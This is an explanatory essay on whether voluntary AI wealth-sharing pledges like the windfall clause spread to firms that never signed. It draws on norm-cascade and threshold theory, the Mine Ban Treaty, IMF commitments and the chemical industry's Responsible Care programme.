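# Whether voluntary AI sharing pledges come to bind firms that never signed

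## What sharing pledges promise and what it means for one to reach an outsider

A sharing pledge is a voluntary promise to give away part of one's wealth, profits or shares. In artificial intelligence (AI), such pledges respond to the worry that a handful of companies could earn a very large part of the world's income if their systems learn to do most of the work people are now paid to do. Some AI companies and founders have promised to share that wealth, but others have not, and nobody yet knows which of them will end up with it.

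This uncertainty makes pledges easy to obtain but also limits what they can do. A company with only a small chance of enormous profits gives up little by promising to share part of them. But the promise covers only that company. If five developers sign a pledge and a sixth earns the profits, all five can keep their word and the public will still receive nothing, unless the pledges have changed what the sixth company does.

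### The common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for a form of cooperation among AI developers that could start without a formal agreement and would not speed up the technology. He proposed a moral norm called the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) only to benefit humanity as a whole, and in keeping with moral ideals that most people share.

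Bostrom argues that the sooner people establish the principle that the potential of superintelligence belongs to everyone, the longer it has to become entrenched as a norm. He expected it to begin as a voluntary moral commitment by responsible people and organisations. A wider group could endorse it later, and states could write it into law and treaties.

He did not think the principle ruled out profit. A firm could satisfy it with what he called a windfall clause, an idea that the EA Forum's *Windfall clause* traces to page 254 of the book. Shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and any excess would be shared equally among all of humanity. States could make a similar agreement about any country whose economy grew to, say, 90% of the world's.

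Bostrom said the benefit depends on many firms adopting such clauses and on the commitments being trustworthy. The claim about entrenchment is also a prediction about how expectations form, and over the years the norm may become established in wording only, with no real commitment behind it.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a contract. A firm commits in advance to donate part of its pre-tax profits if they reach a historically unprecedented level. They measure that level against gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, because a sum that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a world economy that AI had made several times larger. As a rough mark, they treat annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product as a windfall.

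The firm's obligation rises in brackets, like income tax, and each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the percentages as an illustration and a starting point for better-designed versions.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on the profits in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

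In the worked example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, the slice between 0.1% and 1% of world output, which comes to $24.12 billion. It owes 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion, which comes to $464 billion. In total, the firm owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under a tenth of its profits.

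Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. When the report came out, the Saudi state oil company Aramco was the only firm large enough to owe anything, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. The next bracket down has a 1% rate, roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity.

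All this makes the clause cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060, and would then owe the same $488.12 billion every year forever. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost of signing is about $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

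The clause costs a firm little while a windfall is unlikely, but once the firm can see one coming, the clause becomes expensive and the firm has less reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves infer that if managers respect their duties to shareholders, a firm's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises. The firms that sign could therefore tend to be those least likely ever to pay. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, also notes that the commitment looks cheap while profits are small, and argues that its main beneficiaries would be the managers of the firms that sign.

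No major AI developer has publicly signed a windfall clause. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 1 January 2025. The 121 forecasters ended up giving it a 1% chance, and the question resolved as No.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of two firms racing towards artificial general intelligence, still treats the clause as a possible way to slow the race. A firm guaranteed part of the prize even if it loses has less reason to deploy an unsafe system early. If the firms split the prize equally, the model has no conditions under which they deploy recklessly early. In this model the money goes to the rival firm, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would spend it on humanity at large. In both versions, though, the winning firm has to pay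 only if it signed.

The closest thing to a signed clause was a rule that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted for itself in 2019. The rule capped returns for OpenAI's first investors at 100 times their investment, with any surplus going to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company before allowing the change.

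### Four kinds of promise

People use the word "pledge" for commitments of very different strength. The strongest are binding contracts such as the windfall clause, under which the organisation that would receive and distribute the money can sue. One binding promise already in use is the Founders Pledge, under which technology entrepreneurs commit a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

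A contract can also cover some of a signer's dealings with other companies. O'Keefe and colleagues would extend the clause to a signer's subsidiaries, so that it could not avoid paying by moving profits within its corporate group. If a signer sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit under the clause. But a contract cannot bind a rival that has not signed and built its own system with its own money.

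Even a binding contract might not hold. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause under English law, concludes that the remedies for a breach are so weak that the agreement might be unenforceable in practice. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a signer that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone.

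A revocable statement of intent is weaker in law. The best-known example is the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth. A signer who changes their mind breaks no contract. But people and firms may still keep promises that don't legally bind them. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it said it intended to devote about 1% of its equity and profits to its charitable foundation, and it followed through the next year.

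A company can also set up a fund and put assets into it. The developer Anthropic chose this form in October 2026, when it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to an entity it wholly owns (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Shares in a fund are more tangible than a statement. But when the company owns the fund, no independent recipient holds the assets, and much depends on who decides how to use them.

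The last kind of promise is a proposal that all firms be required to give. Morin (2026), relaying press reports, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive to give the US government a stake of about 5%, with the other leading American developers giving similar stakes. Only this kind of promise mentions outsiders. It also commits the firm making it to the least until somebody acts on it, because a firm can recommend a universal duty and give nothing until that duty is imposed.

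### Signers, outsiders and norms

A signer is a person, firm or state that has made a given pledge, whether or not it keeps it. An outsider is one that has not made that pledge. A company that has set up a generous fund of its own is still an outsider to a contract that its competitors have signed but it has not.

A norm is a shared expectation about how the members of a group should act, backed by approval or disapproval. A pledge becomes a norm when people begin to expect the same conduct from firms that never promised it, and think worse of those that fall short. O'Keefe and colleagues hope for something like this. They argue that signing a clause would be a convincing signal of good intentions because it is costly, and that it would strengthen what they saw as an emerging international norm of using AI for the common good. They also report the complaint that much of what companies had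 done in the name of the common good was "ethics washing", with little effect on how they built or sold AI.

Discussions of pledges often conflate three things. Uptake is the share of potential signers who have signed. Fulfilment is whether signers do what they pledged. Influence on outsiders is the change in non-signers' conduct that would not have happened without the pledge.

Suppose ten companies can build the most advanced systems, and four of them pledge a tenth of their profits. Uptake is 40%, and if three of the four pay, fulfilment is 75%. Neither figure measures the pledge's effect on the other six companies. Suppose one of those six starts giving away a tenth of its profits because its customers keep comparing it with the signers. The pledge has then influenced an outsider, but uptake is still 40% because that company has not signed.

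If that company goes on to sign, uptake rises to 50%, and the cause becomes harder to identify. A growing list of signers may mean that the early ones are winning over reluctant companies, or equally that companies which were going to give anyway have found a convenient place to announce it. A pledge can also influence others without being fulfilled, since the companies that made it may quietly abandon it after it has pushed a competitor into a promise that the competitor keeps.

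### Four routes to an outsider

A pledge could change an outsider's conduct in four ways:

- **Imitation:** an outsider copies the signers because it takes their conduct as a guide to what a respectable AI company does, and on some theories the copying speeds up once enough firms have joined.
- **Public and commercial pressure:** customers, investors, campaigners or officials treat a firm that has promised nothing worse than they treat the signers.
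- **Employees:** staff press their own management to match a rival's promise, or leave for the rival.
- **Law:** a legislature turns the voluntary practice into a duty for every firm, including those that opposed it.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several of these forces, but as reasons for a firm to sign. They expect a signer to gain goodwill, recruit scarce researchers more easily and face less risk of heavy taxation or expropriation. On recruitment, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. These gains put pressure on an outsider only if people notice that it has not signed and hold that against it. A signer's advantage in recruiting, for example, does not affect a rival that can still fill its posts.

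Signers could also try to recruit outsiders directly, but the legal effect would depend on the jurisdiction. In California and New York, a court will enforce a promise to charity only if someone has acted on it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that persuading other firms to sign would count, so a signer's influence on its rivals would help make its own promise enforceable. In Britain, the same persuasion could breach competition law, which forbids "concerted practices" between firms. These can include a public announcement that makes a company's future behaviour easier for rivals to predict. If the regulator took that view of a widely advertised windfall clause, the agreements would be void in English law and the firms could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. *England & Wales & Windfalls* calls this reading a stretch, but still advises signers not to urge competitors to join.

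### Why influence is hard to measure

An outsider may share its wealth for reasons unrelated to a pledge. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the episode as a precedent for sharing a windfall, and it also shows that fear of the state can be enough to prompt an offer. If a few rival mining firms had signed a sharing pledge in 1945, the offer would have looked like a result of the pledge.

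AI companies face much the same difficulty. Public anger about lost jobs could lead one firm to sign a pledge and another to set up a fund later, even if the pledge had no influence on the fund. And if large companies typically donate around 1% of profits anyway, the pledge isn't needed to explain why an outsider gives 1%.

The evidence that a pledge influenced an outsider is stronger if the outsider copies the pledge's particular terms, or if its managers mention the signers in documents not meant for publication, than if the outsider merely acts after the signers do. A comparison with similar firms that faced the same public mood but had no rivals that signed would be better still, but such firms may not exist because the leading AI developers are so few and watch each other so closely.

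Sharing can also happen through ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes an arrangement in which people in many countries own shares in the companies that build advanced AI. Such a company could spread its gains widely without donating anything, and a count of pledges and gifts would miss this kind of sharing.

The last obstacle is that no company has yet earned a windfall in O'Keefe and colleagues' sense, so an AI developer that follows the signers today can mostly only copy their promise. Evidence about payment has to come from older pledges, where both signers and outsiders have had years to pay or keep the money.

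## The case that a pledge can spread to firms that never signed

Those who think sharing pledges can reach firms that never signed hope the pledges will spread as earlier moral norms did. Slavery, duelling and laws that kept women from voting were once ordinary. Campaigners changed what people expected, and in time the new expectations reached people and governments that had resisted them. With AI wealth, a few firms would commit first, others would come under pressure to match them, and eventually a company that kept everything would look disreputable. Bostrom expected his common good principle to spread this way, from a few responsible people to international treaties. The theory behind this hope comes mainly from research on states and crowds, so it needs some adapting before it applies to a handful of companies.

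### How norms spread among states

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons.

Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm emerges when individuals, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. They find it very hard to explain these people's motives without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in an ideal. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff and supplies were not spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and they always have to argue against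 an older view. For a sharing pledge, that view would presumably be that profits belong to shareholders.

Once enough states have adopted the norm, a cascade begins and the others join much faster, even without domestic demand for it. Finnemore and Sikkink find "contagion", some scholars' term for this, too passive, because governments, international organisations and campaign networks actively press the holdouts with praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. Holdout governments give way partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say about them. These governments also want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them.

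In the last stage, internalization, people follow the norm almost automatically and no longer argue about it, mostly because of professional training and habit. If sharing AI wealth ever reached this stage, a company's accountants would set aside the public's portion as routinely as they now set aside tax.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that excuses can reveal a norm before anyone's conduct changes. When the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, an AI company that publicly explains why it has not signed a sharing pledge gives some evidence that people expect it to sign. A company that never mentions the subject probably feels no such expectation.

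### How many adopters, and which ones

Their main statistical evidence comes from votes for women. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930, to reach 20 states, about a third of those then existing. About 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Before 1930, no country had granted women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without that pressure.

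From cases like this, Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose that a norm rarely tips before about a third of states have adopted it. They admit that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens or how to predict it, and they don't say that a third is always enough.

Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's practical goal would be in jeopardy without it. France and Britain produced landmines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban may have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to banning them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them.

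A third of eight AI developers would be about three firms. The critical firms would be those with a real chance of earning a windfall. If a small developer with no such prospect signed, the amount of money the public could expect would hardly change.

The content of a norm also affects how likely it is to spread. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, particularly where the link between cause and harm is short, or when they concern equality of legal opportunity. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign never reached a tipping point. Sharing AI profits fits neither description well. The harm of not sharing is economic and would reach people through a long chain of lost jobs and falling wages. But Finnemore and Sikkink also report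 that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, and a schedule of percentages like the windfall clause's is much clearer than a promise to benefit humanity.

### Granovetter's crowd and eight AI developers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how a cascade can depend on one member of a group. He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

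Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. He imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

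In his notation, *r(t)* is the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The next step is then:

*r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*

If 60% of a crowd has joined a riot, the share rioting at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when the next share equals the current one (*F(r) = r*), because everyone whose threshold has been met is already rioting.

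The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose eight firms could sign a sharing pledge, and each will sign once it sees that a certain number of others have. The two groups below differ only in firm D.

| Firm | Signers it needs to see, group 1 | Result | Signers it needs to see, group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Signs | 0 | Signs |
| B | 1 | Signs | 1 | Signs |
| C | 2 | Signs | 2 | Signs |
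| D | 3 | Signs | 4 | Does not sign |
| E | 4 | Signs | 4 | Does not sign |
| F | 5 | Signs | 5 | Does not sign |
| G | 6 | Signs | 6 | Does not sign |
| H | 7 | Signs | 7 | Does not sign |

In the first group, each signature prompts the next until all eight firms sign. In the second, firms A, B and C sign, but D and E each require four existing signers, so the list stays at three. The average threshold is nearly the same in both groups, at 3.5 in the first and 3.625 in the second. The second group stalls even though three of eight firms is above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark.

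Supporters of pledges could take some encouragement from this, because all five firms that refused in the second group would sign if somebody persuaded D, even though their refusals look like broad hostility to sharing. D's signature would bring the total to four, which is enough for E, and the rest would follow in order. A campaign would therefore do better to focus on D than on H, the most reluctant firm.

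Some firms may also have more influence than others. Granovetter considers a person who gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, including 15 of this person's 20 friends there, the person responds as if 52.5% were rioting and would join with a threshold of 50%. In the second group of developers, D might likewise count the market leader as two firms. If the leader were one of the first three signers, D would count four and the chain would be complete.

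With so few firms, a lot depends on luck. If each of the eight had a threshold drawn at random from 0 to 7, all eight would sign in about 29% of cases. In about 34%, no firm would be willing to go first, so none would sign.

Granovetter gives people who would never join a threshold of 100%. If H is such a firm, the cascade stops at seven firms. A firm's threshold could also change over time. Signing a windfall clause costs more as a windfall becomes more likely, so the leading developer's threshold may be rising while campaigners are still collecting early signatures.

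### The committed-minority experiment

Thresholds are hard to observe in real life. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, created conventions in the laboratory and then tried to overturn them. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it without consulting each other. They then saw what their partner had typed, but did not know how large the group was or what the other pairs were doing. Every group soon settled on one name.

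The researchers then had a few confederates in each group start typing a different name and stick to it for the rest of the game. The real participants couldn't tell who the confederates were. Confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and 25% or more of the other five.

None of the smaller minorities succeeded, the largest of which made up 21% of its group. On average, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. All the larger minorities won over most of their group. Where they made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants switched, and at 31% everybody did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

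These results fit a model in which people pick the name they have met most often in recent rounds. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. It rises if people remember more of the past, reaching about 40% in their simulations when people consider their last 100 encounters.

The experiment shows that a small, stubborn group with no special authority or wealth can change what everyone else does. But the confederates persisted because the researchers told them to, and nobody can instruct a pledge's early signers to hold out while their competitors gain on them.

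### Why a payment spreads less easily than a name

In the game described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a player earned 10 cents for matching a partner and lost 10 cents for failing to match. The researchers chose the new name from those that had often caught on in earlier experiments, so that players would have no reason to prefer the old one. Apart from breaking a habit, a player who expected to hear "Mary" therefore gave up nothing by typing "Mary" and gained by matching.

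A company that gives away a tenth of its profits loses that money whether or not its competitors do the same. If seven developers share their profits, the eighth gains nothing directly by joining them, and it may gain a good deal by spending the money on more computing power instead. The others' sharing gives it a reason to share only if customers, staff or officials penalize it for holding back.

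Centola and colleagues simulated a population that prefers the old convention. Each simulated person chooses the name with the highest score, which is its payoff multiplied by the share of recent encounters in which they heard it. A name worth 2 that they heard 40% of the time scores 0.8, so it beats a name worth 1 that they heard 60% of the time, which scores 0.6. A committed minority could replace the old name even when people valued it twice as much as the new one. But people in the simulation earn nothing from a name that nobody else uses, while money that a company keeps does not lose its value when other companies give theirs away.

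*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory study closer to this problem. Participants' preferences shifted gradually, and each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. Such pressure favors whatever most people already do. For now, most developers have not signed, so the first few to sign would be acting against the same pressure that supporters hope will later help the pledge spread.

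Public disapproval strong enough to make a firm sign the clause could still be far too weak to make it pay, because the payment is so much larger than the expected cost of signing. In O'Keefe and colleagues' worked example, the payment in a windfall year is roughly 750 times that expected cost.

### The Mine Ban Treaty and the countries outside it

The best precedent for a commitment spreading beyond its signatories is the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Its members may not make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. The negotiators wanted a ban without exceptions, even if some powerful countries stayed out. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

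Support still grew very quickly. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the norm took off partly because the great powers opposed it. As she notes in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, scholars usually credit weaker players, such as campaign groups that won over middle powers like Canada. She gives more weight to governments' ambition to lead. Campaigners and leading states encouraged this ambition by praising governments that moved early, more than by shaming those that lagged. A mid-sized country could more plausibly gain standing from such a treaty when the great powers had left the leading role open.

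The dates support Petrova's claim that this kind of cascade starts early. In an appendix, she counts 4 states in favour of a ban in August 1994 and 21 in October 1995. By the time Canada announced in April 1996 that it would call a meeting on how to proceed, 29 states, or 15% of the world's total, had asked for an immediate ban. Fifty states attended the launch conference that October, 97 endorsed a declaration the following June, and 122 signed the treaty in December 1997. Public statements, attendance and signatures are not quite the same measure, but the count was already climbing fast at about half the share that Finnemore and Sikkink propose for a tipping point. They place that point more than a year later, at about 60 states in May 1997.

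The treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, followed a similar course. Over 10 days in November 2006, the number of states that supported negotiating an agreement rose from 8 to 30, just before Norway announced its own initiative. In December 2008, 94 states signed the treaty.

If Petrova's argument holds for AI, a pledge might not need the market leader at the start. Smaller developers could improve their reputations by taking the lead when the largest one refused, and praise might bring in more of them than criticism would. The comparison is weaker for results, because a country that gives up mines makes some ground safer even if Russia keeps using them, while a promise to share a windfall gives people money only if the developer earns one.

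Some countries outside the treaty changed their conduct, or at least appeared to. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines in the years that followed. It used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It was also the world's largest funder of mine clearance. American forces fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq during this period, so a lack of occasions to use mines does not fully explain the restraint.

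The treaty can't explain all of this, however. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021), in an issue brief it has since updated, describes the transfers to Ukraine as the end of a 32-year pause on exports, so the pause must have begun around 1992, five years before the treaty existed. President Bill Clinton had also been an early champion of a ban. The treaty therefore did not create the American policy, though it may have helped keep it in place.

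How the United States treated the treaty's members is better evidence of influence. In June 2014, President Obama ended production of landmines and limited their use to the Korean Peninsula, and in January 2020 the first Trump administration lifted those restrictions, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. President Biden restored most of them in June 2022. His officials announced the change in Geneva at a meeting of the treaty's members, which the United States attended only as an observer. Germany, Norway, Spain and Switzerland praised the decision there, as Arms Control Today reported in *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*. The United States evidently cared what the members thought, since it took its new policy to their meeting.

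Bower also argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that treaties made without the most powerful states can generate social pressure. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the mine ban with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers, and makes a similar claim about the cluster munitions treaty. The United States has not joined that treaty either, but according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026), it had not used the weapons in its own operations since 2009.

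Other outsiders ignored the mine ban. Landmine Monitor (2025), the anti-mine campaign's annual survey, found that Russia and Myanmar had used anti-personnel mines extensively. The norm seems to have influenced an outsider that wanted the members' approval and could manage without mines, but to have had little effect on governments that wanted mines and cared less about approval.

### The withdrawals since 2025

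Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025. The demining charity MAG said Finland would follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines again.

These countries had joined late, after the cascade. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded in the next two years, and Finland ratified it in 2012, followed by Poland (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Their most dangerous neighbour stayed outside the treaty, and they left when its conduct made membership look too risky. A developer that had pledged its profits might reason the same way if a rival that had pledged nothing were using its own profits to pull ahead.

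Ukraine, which is still a member, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. In their final report, they expressed "regret" at the five withdrawals, but New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak.

American policy has changed too. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the Biden-era ban on using anti-personnel mines outside Korea and ordered a new policy within 90 days. He called the change a "force multiplier" in a dangerous period, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* again lists the United States among the 12 countries that develop, produce or acquire such mines.

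In March 2026, weapons experts reported that American forces had dropped anti-tank mines near Shiraz, in Iran. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, so the US had not gone back to using the banned weapon. But outsiders could no longer tell what the US government would permit, and in April the campaigners asked Hegseth in Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

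The treaty still binds 162 countries, and the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined as the others were leaving, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, according to the article, which also reports new use of mines by North Korea and Iran as well as by Russia, Myanmar and Ukraine.

### Norms that stall or collapse

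Critics of the life-cycle model say scholars built it from campaigns that worked. Researchers can locate a tipping point only after a norm has tipped, so a norm that stalled at 40% of states would have none to find. The examples also tend to be causes the researchers admire. The political scientist Ryder McKeown calls this a "nice norm bias", as his colleague Charli Carpenter explains on the blog Duck of Minerva. McKeown argues that even a norm people seem to have internalized can reverse, and points to the American use of torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

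Finnemore and Sikkink anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that many norms never reach a tipping point and that no norm is guaranteed to complete the full cycle, and they used the failure of the temperance campaign to ask which norms are likely to succeed. They also wrote that new norms have to compete with other norms. But their account ends with internalization and has no stage for decline.

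García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, keeps the life cycle as a useful guide to research but adds regression as a fourth stage. She argues that people go on disputing a norm even after they have accepted it as valid, and that accepting it doesn't automatically make them comply. A norm can then regress because it becomes obsolete, changes, or is replaced by another.

Granovetter's model allows for decline through a "reverse bandwagon", in which some people leave a riot and their departure prompts others to go. This has not happened to the mine treaty on any scale so far, since the five countries that left all border Russia or lie close to it, and no other member has completed a withdrawal. Granovetter also warns against assuming that people who act alike have come to share a norm. The last firm to sign a pledge may have joined only because the others did, and it would have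 little reason to stay if they left.

McKeown argues that a government that tortures prisoners and denies it still treats torture as shameful, while one that claims the right to torture attacks the norm itself. By that reasoning, a leading AI company that openly argued for keeping its whole windfall could do more damage to a sharing norm than one that signed a pledge and quietly failed to pay. Carpenter finds the idea fresh but is not convinced that McKeown has shown it. She writes that he relies heavily on the American public's indifference to torture, when the reaction of other countries would be a better test. She adds that an open violation might damage the violator's moral authority and leave the norm intact.

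## The case that a pledge stops at those who sign it

Sceptics have three reasons to doubt that a sharing pledge will change what outsiders do. The firms that sign may be the ones that would have shared anyway or that have the least to lose. Others may sign to escape criticism and then carry on as before. Outsiders may also find criticism much easier to bear than sharing. The evidence comes mostly from treaties and industry pollution programmes, where researchers can compare signers with outsiders over many years.

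### Who signs

Governments mostly keep the treaties they sign, and by the 1990s some scholars had concluded that treaties work well with little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what members would have done anyway. They illustrate this with a story about a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as many mistakes at concerts there as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsing is a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, just as governments pick treaties they expect to be able to keep.

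If a company already gives away 1% of its profits and then promises to give away 1%, it will almost certainly keep its promise, but the promise will have changed nothing.

Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tested for this kind of selection using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which commits countries that accept it not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in about 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76%, which looks like a strong effect. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions, even after controlling for other differences she could measure.

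But much of the change came before countries signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing, and from then on these countries behaved much like those that had already signed. Von Stein then adjusted for influences that nobody can observe directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain countries.

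Her dates show that these countries changed their policies before they signed, and the IMF helped bring this about. Each year its officials pressed countries that had not yet signed to remove restrictions, and they usually urged a country to sign only once it had done so. A commitment that screens new members can therefore change the policies of outsiders who want to join. The IMF commitment had much less effect on countries that never signed, since they were always more likely to have restrictions. A sharing pledge that accepts any firm willing to sign gives up even this influence over outsiders.

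A windfall clause may also attract mostly developers with little chance of a windfall. Even a long list of such signers would give the developer most likely to earn one no new reason to share.

### Responsible Care

Symbolic adoption means adopting a norm in words without changing conduct. One of the best-studied cases comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

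King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox used the reports of toxic releases that the American government requires from plants, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

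The members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members relative to their industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, so they did not blame the programme for it, but none of their tests showed that members had improved faster.

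Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubted these methods because the first comparison did not correct for the kinds of firm that choose to join, and the second depended on the few plants whose membership changed. So they looked for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to a given plant. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey makes the chemical company Dow more likely to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes more likely to be a member.

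With this correction and data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they still found that members' plants did not cut pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per worker was 7% to 9% higher. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), has a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count it among studies suggesting that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive, though they also cite research that found such programmes effective.

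The programme did improve its members' performance on accidents, as the same two economists found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A sharing pledge is closer to the pollution case, because the firm bears the burden and others benefit.

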